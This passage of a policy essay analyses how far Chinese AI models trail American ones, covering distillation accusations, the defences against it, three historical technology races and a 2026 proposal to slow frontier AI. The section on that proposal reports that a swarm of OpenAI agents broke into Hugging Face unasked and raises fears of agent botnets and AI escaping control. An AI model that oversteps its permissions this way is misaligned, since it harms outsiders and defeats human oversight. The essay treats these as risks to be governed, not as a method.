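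A match between IFP's remainder and Epoch's estimate of seven months is also less reassuring than it looks. If compute alone should put China 13 months behind and it is really seven months behind, the six-month difference could come from distillation, stolen secrets, better Chinese methods or an error in the 13-month estimate. If models held back from release make the true gap nine months, only four months remain to be explained.

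### The ways to follow fast

To distil a model, a developer sends it a large number of prompts and trains its own model to produce similar responses. Many developers distil their own models to make smaller versions, and OpenAI sells tools for this, as CNAS (2026) notes. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission.

Distillation is attractive because the alternative, reinforcement learning, is expensive. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. Hindustan Times reports that American companies now spend more than half their compute on this and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A rival can learn from the successful attempts without paying for the compute used on the failed ones. DeepSeek raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6 to 45.8 percent by training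 it on 800,000 examples from its most powerful model.

Imitation has limits, however. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) explains that a model trained on good answers sees few of the mistakes it will later make, so it may not learn how to recover from them. Chinese models could therefore do better on tests than in long, messy jobs. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* finds that the benefits of imitation vary widely and are largest where a laboratory has not yet built its own training for a skill.

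Companies can also keep up by copying ideas. Once one company shows that a method works, others know it is worth their time and money. Several laboratories built reasoning models within months of o1. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. According to a source cited in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if ChatGPT had not appeared.

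Followers can also buy some of what they need at a discount. American laboratories pay high prices for new data and for the simulated tasks used in reinforcement learning. ChinaTalk reports that suppliers often sell the same material more widely and cheaply a few months later. This probably saves followers money, but nobody has published a good estimate of how many months it takes off their lag.

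Espionage is the hardest to measure, because successful theft leaves little public evidence. Parrack warns that American laboratories are not on course to protect their secrets from a foreign government, and that theft of model weights could erase much of the lead overnight. Chinese developers also use American chips, whether bought, smuggled or rented, which directly increases their computing power.

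### The accusations and the replies

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of running more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI and Google published evidence of similar campaigns that month, according to Wildeford and Bearman's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*. Just Security reports that OpenAI said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from American models and disguised their access through other companies' services.

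MiniMax accounted for roughly 13 million of the exchanges in Anthropic's report. It concentrated on agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software over many steps. Moonshot accounted for over 3.4 million exchanges and DeepSeek for just over 150,000. The February figures are therefore much weaker evidence about DeepSeek than about the other two companies, though a small number of well-chosen prompts can still be valuable.

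Anthropic's September report covered five Chinese companies and more than 180 million messages over five months. Most came from Alibaba, whose campaign of 151 million exchanges targeted software engineering and other long tasks. Xiaomi collected its customers' coding sessions with Claude. The rise in reported copying since February may reflect better detection as well as more copying. On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency also accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

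The case against R1 is older and more circumstantial. According to the America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, a House committee judged it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had unlawfully distilled OpenAI's models. The institute adds that DeepSeek's model often introduced itself as ChatGPT. That is weak evidence on its own, because ChatGPT's answers are so common online that any model trained on web pages will have some in its training data.

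The White House says Moonshot trained K3 using banned American chips in Thailand and data taken illicitly from American laboratories. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such data. The Chinese government rejects the charge of distillation, and several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress. In Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), Chinese scholars call distillation a widely accepted industry technique that Washington has recast as theft.

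CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* describes a letter in which some American technology companies opposed a ban on open-weight models and rejected the claim that Kimi was built on stolen material. They wanted lawmakers to address unlawful copying separately from a method that every major laboratory uses. OpenAI later signed the letter.

Outsiders can't check most of this, because the account records belong to the companies making the accusations. The volume of messages and the use of fraudulent accounts make it hard to believe nothing happened. But we can't tell from the number of messages how much they improved a particular model.

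### The countermeasures so far

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for accounts that seem to be harvesting data. They have also moved to close a loophole, discovered in August, that exposed the hidden reasoning. Anthropic charges for suspicious requests even when Claude refuses to answer. It says the measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, and may cost it 5 to 7 percent of its revenue. OpenAI asked people to try to recover the hidden reasoning, and says their success rate has fallen from 54 percent to less than 1 percent.

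Cutting the data by 90 percent would not necessarily cut the benefit by as much. Distilling R1 took about four billion tokens, the word fragments that models process and generate. Epoch estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. A 90 percent cut would leave 10 billion, still more than the R1 experiments needed, but a 99 percent cut would leave one billion, which is less than they needed.

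Chinese developers also have ways around the defences. Resellers offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. In programming, a developer can see which files a model edits and which tests it runs, even when its reasoning is hidden. Chinese laboratories can run the code to find out which attempts worked and train on those.

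The months after October 2026 may give the first real test of how much Chinese models depend on distilling American ones. DeepSeek is reportedly struggling with the new defences. Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases too, but its problem is a shortage of chips after Washington tightened the rules on foreign data centres. Because both restrictions arrived in the same autumn, if the gap widens in 2027, it will not be possible to tell from that alone how much is due to the end of easy distillation.

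### The case for Chinese engineering

Kyle Chan told the House Select Committee on China in April 2026 that there is a limit to how much distillation can improve a model. He pointed to innovations that Chinese laboratories have published and that American researchers respect. One of DeepSeek's best-known inventions, multi-head latent attention, compresses the data a model stores about the text it has already processed, so the model needs less memory and the same chips can serve more users. Another, GRPO, reduces the computation needed for reinforcement learning. It compares several answers to the same question, so the developer doesn't have to train a second model to judge them.

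The chip shortage may have encouraged this work. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how export controls pushed Chinese developers towards models that need less compute and software that gets more out of permitted chips. China also has the researchers for this work. More than half the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, judging by papers at the main AI conference, though many work in the United States.

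In *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) disputes the emphasis on copying on technical grounds. He works at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils other models. He writes that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point, and that the large gains come later, from reinforcement learning the laboratory must do itself. In his view, Chinese experts could write similar starting data, but laboratories prefer distillation because it is much cheaper and less trouble than managing people. If he is right, ending distillation completely would raise Chinese costs and cause some delay, but China could replace the capability it lost.

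Epoch AI doubts that Chinese efficiency explains the narrow gap. Testing new ideas takes compute, so richer laboratories can test more of them. They also pay better, with junior researchers earning about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Chinese inventions are usually public, and if an American laboratory adopts one, both sides become more efficient and the ratio of their efficiency stays the same.

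This last point is strong, but Chinese skill still matters. A weak laboratory could collect 100 billion tokens from Claude and still fail to build GLM-5.3. Chinese engineers had to design the model, train it on scarce chips and do the reinforcement learning that imitation can't replace. Distillation seems to have made good engineering more valuable, which is one reason nobody has managed to work out how much each contributed.

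### Would China keep its pace if America slowed?

China would probably slow down too, but mostly after it had partly caught up. A laboratory seven months behind has seven months of newer American models to learn from, but as the gap closes it has less to learn from them and must rely more on its own research. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a mathematical study of agreements to restrain AI, includes this effect.

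In that study, a follower that learns nothing from the leader needs 71 percent of the leader's research capacity to keep pace. Capacity grows with the square root of compute, so the follower needs half the leader's compute. By the same rule, Chinese laboratories would have only 25 percent of American capacity with a sixteenth of the compute, and only 53 percent even at the ratio of 3.5 to 1. The study describes a future in which AI greatly speeds up research, so these percentages are only suggestive for 2026.

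IFP's calculation implies a smaller slowdown. In it, an unaided China is 13 months behind but still progresses as fast as the United States, provided that Chinese compute keeps growing at the same rate and new methods keep arriving. On those assumptions, if American models stopped improving, China could catch up after about seven months with the help of distillation. It could pull ahead only once it had enough compute of its own to pass the American level, about 13 months after the stop. It would take longer if many of the new methods come from American laboratories.

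China's progress would therefore probably slow but not stop. How much it slowed would also depend on what the United States had cut. A smaller NSF budget would hardly affect American frontier models for several years, so until then Chinese laboratories could learn as much from them as before.

Some Chinese developers already want to depend less on American models. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that unless China learned to originate as well as imitate, it would "forever be a follower". ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models, according to AI Under Heaven. Reported reasons include fear of the White House and a belief that copying Claude could keep narrowing the gap but would hardly ever let ByteDance pull ahead. If ByteDance obeys the ban and its models still stay within about seven months of the frontier, that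 will suggest IFP overestimates how much distillation helps, at least for a company with that much money.

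## Three earlier contests: missiles, Japanese computers and telephone networks

Americans have feared losing a technology to a rival before. In the late 1950s they feared a Soviet lead in missiles, and in the 1980s a Japanese plan for intelligent computers. Both fears were largely false alarms, but North America did lose its makers of telephone equipment while China's Huawei grew. For each contest we can ask whether Americans judged the rival's strength correctly, whether an American withdrawal caused its rise, and whether the fear of losing itself did harm. We can't infer from three famous cases how often such warnings come true, but they help explain why some are right and others wrong.

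### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Within weeks it also launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed that his country was mass-producing ICBMs. CIA analysts accepted this as fact, according to *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 2011), a declassified history from the agency.

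The analysts could follow Soviet test flights, but they had not identified a single launch site outside the test ranges, so they based their forecast of February 1960 on assumed factory output. The low figure assumed one missile plant and the high figure assumed two. Air Force intelligence expected even higher numbers from 1962 onwards.

| Date | Actual launchers | Main forecast | Air Force forecast |
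|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

*Soviet ICBM launchers, from Parkinson and Potter. The actual numbers come from later American analysis.*

The main forecast of Soviet ICBM launchers for mid-1961 was at least 35 times too high. The first Soviet ICBM was enormous, and its fuel could not stay in the missile for long, so Soviet leaders built only a few launchers and waited for a smaller successor. Forecasts of Huawei's chip production based only on SMIC's capacity run a similar risk.

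Some of the evidence had correctly suggested that the Soviet Union was not rushing to build a large missile force. In November 1958 a panel of outside experts expected 20 to 30 more Soviet test flights by the following July. By August there had been only 15, and the panel concluded that the Soviet programme was not a crash effort after all. CIA analysts also calculated that a large missile force would need up to 500,000 construction workers, and found no sign of them. The Air Force replied that American intelligence was missing the evidence. This was hard to disprove because American spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union.

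US spy planes stopped flying over the Soviet Union in May 1960, when Soviet forces shot one down on its way to photograph two suspected missile sites. Satellites replaced them that August, and by the summer of 1961 their pictures were good enough to identify launch sites. By then, Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, had told them that the missile gap was a hoax.

In September 1961 the intelligence agencies cut their estimate of the current Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers. They now expected 75 to 125 by mid-1963, according to the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The actual number in mid-1963 was 91. The Air Force still disagreed with the lower estimate and thought the Soviet Union already had about 50 launchers, partly because it took Khrushchev's aggressive foreign policy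 as a sign that he had the missiles to back it up.

Several parties gained from the error. The Air Force, which wanted more bombers and missiles, consistently gave the highest estimates, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. Parkinson and Potter conclude that the 36 dissenting footnotes in the August 1960 estimate served the services' short-term interests. John F. Kennedy used the gap against the Republicans in his 1960 presidential campaign. Khrushchev enjoyed for several years the prestige of a missile force he had not paid for.

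The missile gap was in America's favour. By the end of 1961 the United States had roughly 60 ICBMs and 80 missiles on submarines. Kennedy's administration kept building missiles after it learned that the United States was ahead, and the American force reached 1,054 ICBMs in 1967. The Soviet Union overtook it in numbers around 1970. The Soviet build-up began while the United States was adding missiles even faster, so it was not caused by an American withdrawal. American missiles probably encouraged the Soviet effort, though American analysts believed that Soviet leaders had wanted several hundred ICBMs all along.

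The American build-up also contributed to the Cuban missile crisis. In 1961 the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, mostly aimed at Europe, but very few missiles that could reach the United States. Putting medium-range missiles in Cuba in 1962 was a quick way to make up the difference. Historians usually list this among Khrushchev's motives, along with protecting Cuba from an American invasion. But the fear of the late 1950s also had some good effects, because it led Washington to fund science teaching and research, as Burrows wants it to do again.

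In some ways, AI is easier to measure than Soviet missiles were. Anyone can test a Chinese model the day it is released, so an error as large as the one made in 1960 could hardly last for years. Estimates of unreleased models, military systems and smuggled chips are much less certain. AI is also easier to copy. A photograph of an American missile would have been little help in building one, but Chinese developers can train their models on the answers of American ones. The American build-up of the 1960s gave the Soviet Union a reason to build more missiles, while an American build-up in AI can give China both a reason to follow and some of the means.

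### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

In 1981 Japan announced a national project to develop a new kind of computer, the Fifth Generation. Its machines would store facts and rules and draw conclusions from them, using a method called logic programming. For example, a program with the rules "every whale is a mammal" and "every mammal breathes air" can derive that whales breathe air, without a programmer spelling out the steps. Japanese researchers hoped that machines with many processors could do this fast enough to understand language and give expert advice.

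The project ran from 1982 to 1992. It received 54.15 billion yen (about $417 million) and employed around 100 young engineers, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993). At the 1982 exchange rate, the budget would have been about $220 million.

Donahue's *The Next Generation Computer* describes the project as an attempt to overtake the American computer industry. Many American experts saw it that way at the time, although the project did not plan to sell any products and was open to foreign researchers. They had some reason to worry, because Japanese companies had already taken much of the world market for televisions and cars and were about to do the same with memory chips. Miller (2012), a paper written in the 1980s and made public much later, cites this experience in other industries and finds "almost unanimous agreement" that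 national security required American dominance in computing.

In response, DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, started the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and spent about $1 billion on it over ten years. DARPA promised the Army a self-driving vehicle, the Air Force an electronic assistant for pilots, and the Navy a battle management system. American computer and chip companies also founded a joint research centre in Texas, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC). In 1984 Congress relaxed antitrust law to make such cooperation between competitors less risky.

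By June 1992, the Japanese project was "fizzling to a close", according to the New York Times. The project's head, Kazuhiro Fuchi, said that critics who had once called it reckless now complained that it had failed to reach its grand goals.

One reason was that ordinary chips improved too quickly. Companies sold them by the million and could afford to redesign them every few years, so a specialised machine for a few researchers soon fell behind. The project's software ended up on ordinary computers, according to KubeDojo's *The Japanese Threat*. Japan's government also spent ten years funding a poor approach to AI, logic programming. People had to write down the rules, which took a great deal of work, and the resulting programs coped badly with unforeseen situations. The AI that succeeded later learns from data instead.

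American spending can't have been what stopped Japan, because the United States had much the same trouble. DARPA never got the thinking machines it had promised. Gwern, an independent writer, argues in a review of the standard history of DARPA's Strategic Computing programme that its expert systems and robots failed because the problems were hard or needed computing power that did not yet exist, and that individual managers' decisions mattered little. That history, *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), reports that even DARPA's veterans disagreed about the programme's goals and achievements, though most believed it had made a historic contribution to computing.

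The United States led computing in the 1990s, mainly through personal computers, processors, software and the internet. The internet grew out of research that DARPA had funded since the 1960s, before anyone worried about Japanese competition. This supports the case for public research, but not the idea that Washington must match each project a rival announces.

Americans overestimated the Fifth Generation project but were right to worry about Japanese memory chips. The project was a poor indicator of Japan's strength because it received far more attention than the companies that were improving existing products.

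This fear did fairly little harm. DARPA spent money on demonstrations of technology that was not ready, and exaggerated promises in both the US and Japan added to the disappointment with AI at the end of the 1980s, when funding fell. Miller suggested that the Japanese had done "a great service" by drawing attention to advanced computing. Britain, France and West Germany started research projects too.

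*“AI for Social Good” and the First AI Arms Race* (Garvey, 2020) compares this contest with the present one between the United States and China. The comparison is a good reason not to take announcements at face value, such as China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, but a weaker reason to expect China to fail. Japan was an American ally that relied on an unproven method, whereas Chinese companies are using one that already works. They also compete with each other and release new models every few months, so a bad technical choice sets them back months instead of a decade. And they can switch to a better method as soon as an American laboratory shows that it works.

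### The North American telephone companies

In 1999 the world's largest maker of telecommunications equipment (the switches, optical links and radio stations used in phone networks) was Lucent, an American company with 153,000 employees. The second largest was Nortel, of Canada. By 2009 Lucent had merged into the French company Alcatel, which Nokia later bought, and Nortel was bankrupt. By 2020 two Chinese companies, Huawei and ZTE, had 38 percent of the world market, and North America had no large maker of its own.

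In *Who Lost Lucent?*, published in American Affairs, ITIF president Robert Atkinson argues that American policy and Chinese subsidies were to blame for Lucent's decline. His account starts with AT&T, the telephone monopoly that owned Lucent's predecessor, Western Electric, and the research centre Bell Labs. Telephone customers paid for this research through their bills. It produced inventions including the transistor, the laser and the solar cell, according to the National Academies' *Renewing U.S. Telecommunications Research* (2006).

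The Justice Department broke up AT&T in 1984 to increase competition. The new local phone companies no longer had to buy from Western Electric, and Ericsson and Nortel considered the break-up the key to their growth in the United States. Bell Labs also lost its secure income, and industry's support for long-term telecommunications research declined. The loss of this funding was close to a cut in public research money, although the money had come from phone bills instead of taxes.

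In 1996 Congress opened local telephone service to competition. More than 2,000 new phone companies raised $82 billion by the end of 1999, and many bought equipment from Lucent and Nortel on credit. By 2000 Lucent had lent its customers $1.5 billion and Nortel $1.4 billion. When the new companies failed, both manufacturers lost customers and money. Lucent's revenue fell from about $30 billion to $12 billion in two years. The Swedish company Ericsson also suffered in the crash, but it kept more of its research staff than its sales seemed to justify. A Swedish bank and the Wallenberg family controlled most of its votes and were willing to accept losses until the market recovered.

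China's government had meanwhile been building an industry. It required foreign companies that wanted to sell there to manufacture with Chinese partners and share their technology. The Belgian subsidiary of the American company ITT was the first to agree. In the 1980s it handed over its most advanced telephone switch and trained Chinese engineers to make it. Imports fell from the whole Chinese market in 1982 to none of it in 2000, when Chinese companies had 40 percent and joint ventures with foreign companies had the rest. Engineers moved between companies, and some took what they had learned from working on China's first digital switch to Huawei. Atkinson also thinks the United States gave Beijing another reason to develop its own equipment in 1989, when it banned equipment sales to China after the killings around Tiananmen Square.

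### What Chinese state credit was worth

Huawei had access to as much as $75 billion in state support, according to *State Support Helped Fuel Huawei's Global Rise* (Yap, 2019), a Wall Street Journal investigation. About $25 billion of it was tax breaks, $2 billion was discounts on land and $1.6 billion was grants. The remaining $46 billion was mostly credit. It seems to consist of $16 billion in loans and other financing for Huawei and its customers, and $30 billion in credit lines that two state banks made available to its customers.

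A credit line is a promise to lend, and Huawei says its customers seldom used more than 10 percent of the $30 billion. An executive said in 2011 that one of the banks had lent those customers $10 billion since 2004. Both statements could be true if the customers repaid their loans quickly. Either way, the $75 billion figure overstates the value of the support, much as the announced size of a Chinese guidance fund overstates what it spends.

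The interest rate is a better guide to the subsidy. The banks lent to phone companies in poorer countries at about 3 percent, around half of China's benchmark rate. On $10 billion of loans, that discount would be worth about $300 million a year. The value was probably higher, because many of these borrowers would have paid well above the Chinese rate elsewhere, and some could not have borrowed at all. Pakistan, for instance, lacked the money for a surveillance system in its capital. A Chinese state bank offered to lend it $124.7 million and waive most of the interest if it bought the system from Huawei without considering competitors.

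Lucent had also won orders by lending to its customers, but it lent its own money and lost it when the customers failed. Chinese state banks carried much of that risk for Huawei. With this help, Huawei could undercut its rivals by about 30 percent, according to analysts and customers Yap interviewed.

Huawei told the South China Morning Post that it had received some policy support but no special treatment (*Huawei says relationship with Chinese government ‘no different’ from any other private*). Other governments also help their exporters. Sweden provided about $10 billion in credit assistance for its whole technology and telecommunications sector, but Cisco, Huawei's largest American competitor, received only $44.5 million in public assistance of all kinds after 2000.

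### Did American withdrawal cause Huawei's rise?

Atkinson believes that Nortel, and possibly Lucent, would still exist if there had been no Huawei. This is doubtful for Lucent, because its worst losses came in 2001 and 2002, and Huawei sold only about half a billion dollars' worth of equipment outside China in 2002. Knowledge at Wharton attributes Lucent's first disappointing results, in 1999, to Nortel beating it to market with faster optical equipment and to slow habits left over from Lucent's years inside a monopoly.

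Nortel lasted long enough to meet serious Chinese competition, but it had other problems. Calof, Mirabeau and Richards (2015), in *Towards an environmental awareness model integrating formal and informal mechanisms*, studied its collapse through 133 interviews and several surveys. Nortel's customers said the main reason was its failure to adapt to their needs. Nortel spent only 8.5 percent of its research money on future and emerging products, and over half on products near the end of their useful lives. The University of Ottawa says the study began with an offer of funding from Jean Monty, Nortel's chief executive until 1997. The study covers the years from 1997 onwards, so the blame falls on his successors. This calls for some caution, though customers had no obvious motive to protect him.

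Espionage may have hurt Nortel as well. Its former head of cybersecurity found that Chinese hackers had been inside its computers since at least 2000. He thinks its documents probably reached Huawei, but Atkinson offers no direct proof of this.

Ericsson and Nokia also faced Huawei and remained large, which is the best evidence that Chinese competition alone did not destroy the North American companies. But Huawei took business from healthy competitors too, which suggests it would have grown without Lucent's collapse. The fall of the North American companies made Huawei's rise easier by removing two rivals and releasing experienced people. Some former Nortel employees later helped Huawei develop 5G, according to the Ottawa Business Journal's *‘Nortel did not need to die’*.

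Washington underestimated its rival in telephone networks, the opposite of its mistake in the missile gap. In 1998 a US trade agency described foreign companies as well positioned in China. As late as 2009, a member of a congressional commission on China called it "farfetched" that Huawei would soon catch up with leading American companies. *The Huawei Moment*, a paper from Georgetown University's CSET, considers the causes of the American decline debatable, but faults the government for not monitoring the decline or using its powers to respond.

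There was too little fear at the time to do much damage. The harm came later, when Washington decided Chinese equipment was a security risk. Removing it from small American networks cost about $5 billion, and cutting Huawei off from TSMC helped SMIC.

The warning about China comes closest to being right in the contest over telephone networks. The United States lost support for long-term research, its companies cut their own research, and Western companies sold China technology that helped it catch up. But nobody slowed down on purpose to make a technology safer, so the contest offers little evidence about pacing. It also suggests that a collapse in private investment is a danger, which people debating research budgets tend to overlook. Lucent and Nortel fell when a private investment boom collapsed, and the American lead in AI depends heavily on private investment. Some of that investment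 is circular, because suppliers of chips and computing invest in AI companies that then buy from them. A crash could reduce American spending on AI faster than any White House budget request.

The telephone industry also changed much more slowly than AI does. A new generation of mobile networks comes about once a decade, and phone companies keep their equipment for years, so a manufacturer that loses its customers may wait a long time for another chance. Most users of an AI model can switch to a better one within days or weeks. Huawei spent years learning what its rivals knew through joint ventures and trained engineers, while distillation can pass on part of a model's ability within months. A lead in AI models may therefore be easier to lose than a lead in telephone switches was, but easier to win back if the country still has the researchers and the chips.

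## The 2026 proposal to slow frontier AI development

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that the leading AI companies slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. First, AI systems now do a growing share of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and Amodei thinks this has drastically sped up progress since the summer. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He fears that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

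Amodei saw little point in slowing down in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Researchers can learn much more from today's models. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability, if companies used it well, would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Companies would keep training models, but they would take the time to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

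### Three steps and a condition

In the plan's first step, each company would give a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that the evaluators could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. An agreement between competitors to slow down may break antitrust law, so they would need a government waiver. The last step is to seek an agreement with China and other authoritarian states. The most ambitious version is a global pause, which Amodei considers unlikely, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*.

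Amodei says democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, because Chinese projects would otherwise overtake them, as quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. He therefore wants to keep the lead as large as possible. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he supports restrictions on selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against the theft of models, and action against unauthorised distillation.

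America can slow down and still extend its lead if China slows more. Amodei needs the measures against China because he hopes to gain a year or two, while Chinese models are only about seven months behind, or nine counting the models American companies have not yet released. If China kept its pace, American companies would use up the whole lead within the first year. Anthropic hopes such measures would give America a lead of 12 to 24 months, which is about as much time as Amodei wants.

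He also favored a large lead in an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, where he worried that if the two countries were nearly even, it would be rational for both to keep pushing ahead. Anthropic has also argued that the United States is most likely to engage China successfully on safety if it first defends its advantage in compute.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, pacing, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei still considered a complete stop neither feasible nor desirable and wanted to keep the export controls.

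### The replies

Other company heads quickly supported him. Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company had been discussing the same idea for weeks and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Aditya Sinha points out in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* that these endorsements committed them to little, because none of them said how fast development should go. Sinha also reports that in August the heads of Meta, Nvidia and Musk's own AI company had telephoned Trump to stop a plan for an industry regulator, arguing that it would entrench the three leading laboratories.

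Trump rejected the proposal. He said the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026). He also called the fear of AI a hoax, and asked when an industry's leaders had ever wanted regulation that would bankrupt them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead, nothing else would matter. Amodei agrees that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, but he and Bessent disagree about how much of the American lead the United States can safely give up. House Speaker Mike Johnson objected to a moratorium, which Amodei had not proposed.

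According to 80,000 Hours, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has said the United States is only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts". He responded to Amodei that the leading companies need nobody's permission to slow down and are already legally liable for the harm their products do. Sinha replies that the July attack hit outsiders who had never chosen to use OpenAI's agents, and that a court can award damages only after the harm is done. Amodei wants an agreement because a company that slows down alone loses customers to its competitors.

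Some critics suspect that Anthropic, which is preparing to sell shares to the public, wants rules that would keep smaller rivals out. Sinha takes this seriously but notes that the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic in March, which would be odd if the company controlled its regulators. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert raises a more practical objection in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, arguing that nobody can measure the frontier, so it would be hard to tell whether companies had slowed down.

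According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the essay an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude China from global AI governance. Chinese readers have some reason to think so, because the essay proposes that Washington restrict China's chips so that America can be careful, and it offers China little in return until the last step.

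### How dangerous would a Chinese lead be?

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. China could have the best model for a month without being able to do anything new to the United States. A lead becomes dangerous when it gives one country a specific ability that the other can't counter, such as a cyberattack on weapons that the defenders can't detect or repair. Even then, military power also requires factories, minerals, energy and trained soldiers.

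Bauschard also argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control while assuming it would obey Beijing. This is unfair to Amodei, who says that Chinese projects would risk losing control of AI and that, if they kept control, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones. His claim that American companies are carefully preventing the risks that Chinese ones would run is weaker, because his essay was prompted by an American company's loss of control over its own agents.

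How much a lead in AI matters depends largely on whether it lasts. RAND, an American research organisation, describes two opposing views. AI may spread like earlier technologies, with the leader's advantage fading as rivals imitate it, or it may let the leader entrench its position permanently. A Chinese lead of a few months would be a modest problem on the first view and possibly a permanent one on the second. The second view also gives China reason to fear an American lead. Bauschard cites a warning from FP Analytics that China might act against Taiwan or sabotage American AI if it believed American companies were close to a decisive advantage.

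Qian doubts that any lead would feel large enough. People in Washington told Qian they would be more comfortable with pacing if America were further ahead, but nobody could say how far. They tend to count China's other strengths toward its position in AI, and Qian thinks most of these matter little over the length of a slowdown. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power can't replace missing chips. There is also little sign that Chinese researchers are leaving America. Of 100 who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025. If Qian is right, a policy of getting further ahead before slowing down could postpone the slowdown forever.

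### Compute as the real advantage

In the Forethought analysis, Parrack assumes that slowing frontier AI development is justified on safety grounds and asks whether the United States could do it without giving up too much of its lead over China. The government might, for example, cap the compute that laboratories use for research while still letting them sell and use AI. Parrack thinks the United States could slow down in this way because China would need years to close the American lead in compute, while the American lead in research is only a few months.

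The argument depends on how much faster research goes with more compute. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast. This fits a rule in which speed grows with the square root of compute (the square root of 3.5 is about 1.87). Under that rule, four times the compute would double the speed.

Under the same rule, slowing down seems to require little sacrifice. Suppose the American laboratory has 35 units of research compute and the Chinese one has 10. If the American laboratory cuts its research compute to 20 units, it still has twice as much as its rival and works 1.4 times as fast. It can use the other 15 units for safety research or for customers. It could also cut its research compute to 10 units and match the Chinese laboratory's speed.

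But matching China's research speed might not be enough to keep the lead. If American laboratories work 1.9 times as fast, they should gain almost 11 months on their Chinese rivals every year. Epoch AI found no such widening over three years, during which the gap averaged seven months. Fast-following, in which Chinese laboratories copy American advances, probably explains much of why the gap hasn't grown. If so, the lead of a laboratory that slowed to the Chinese speed would shrink until there was little left to copy. Parrack expects compute to matter more as AI does more of the research, which would make the American advantage in speed easier to see.

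Parrack also argues that pacing may not slow development at all. OpenAI lost weeks to months in 2026 through failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and a steadier company might have avoided some of these. The argument is plausible but rests mainly on one company's bad year. Pacing would also give laboratories time to protect their secrets, which would make the lead more secure if they used the time that way.

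Finally, Parrack thinks the American advantage in compute for using AI could rise from nine to one to about 17 to one. If China has 10 units of compute, the United States has 90, and each uses five for research, China has five left for everything else and the United States has 85, or 17 times as many. But this assumes that American companies together use only as much compute for research as China does. If four competing companies each used five units, the ratio would be 14 to one.

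Having many AI workers helps a country less if it is slow to use them. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* also expects the American advantage in chips to carry over to models, but thinks China is most likely to dominate in applications because it is already better at most advanced manufacturing. Having nine times the compute would help the US more with software and research than with factories.

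### Limits on research and delayed releases

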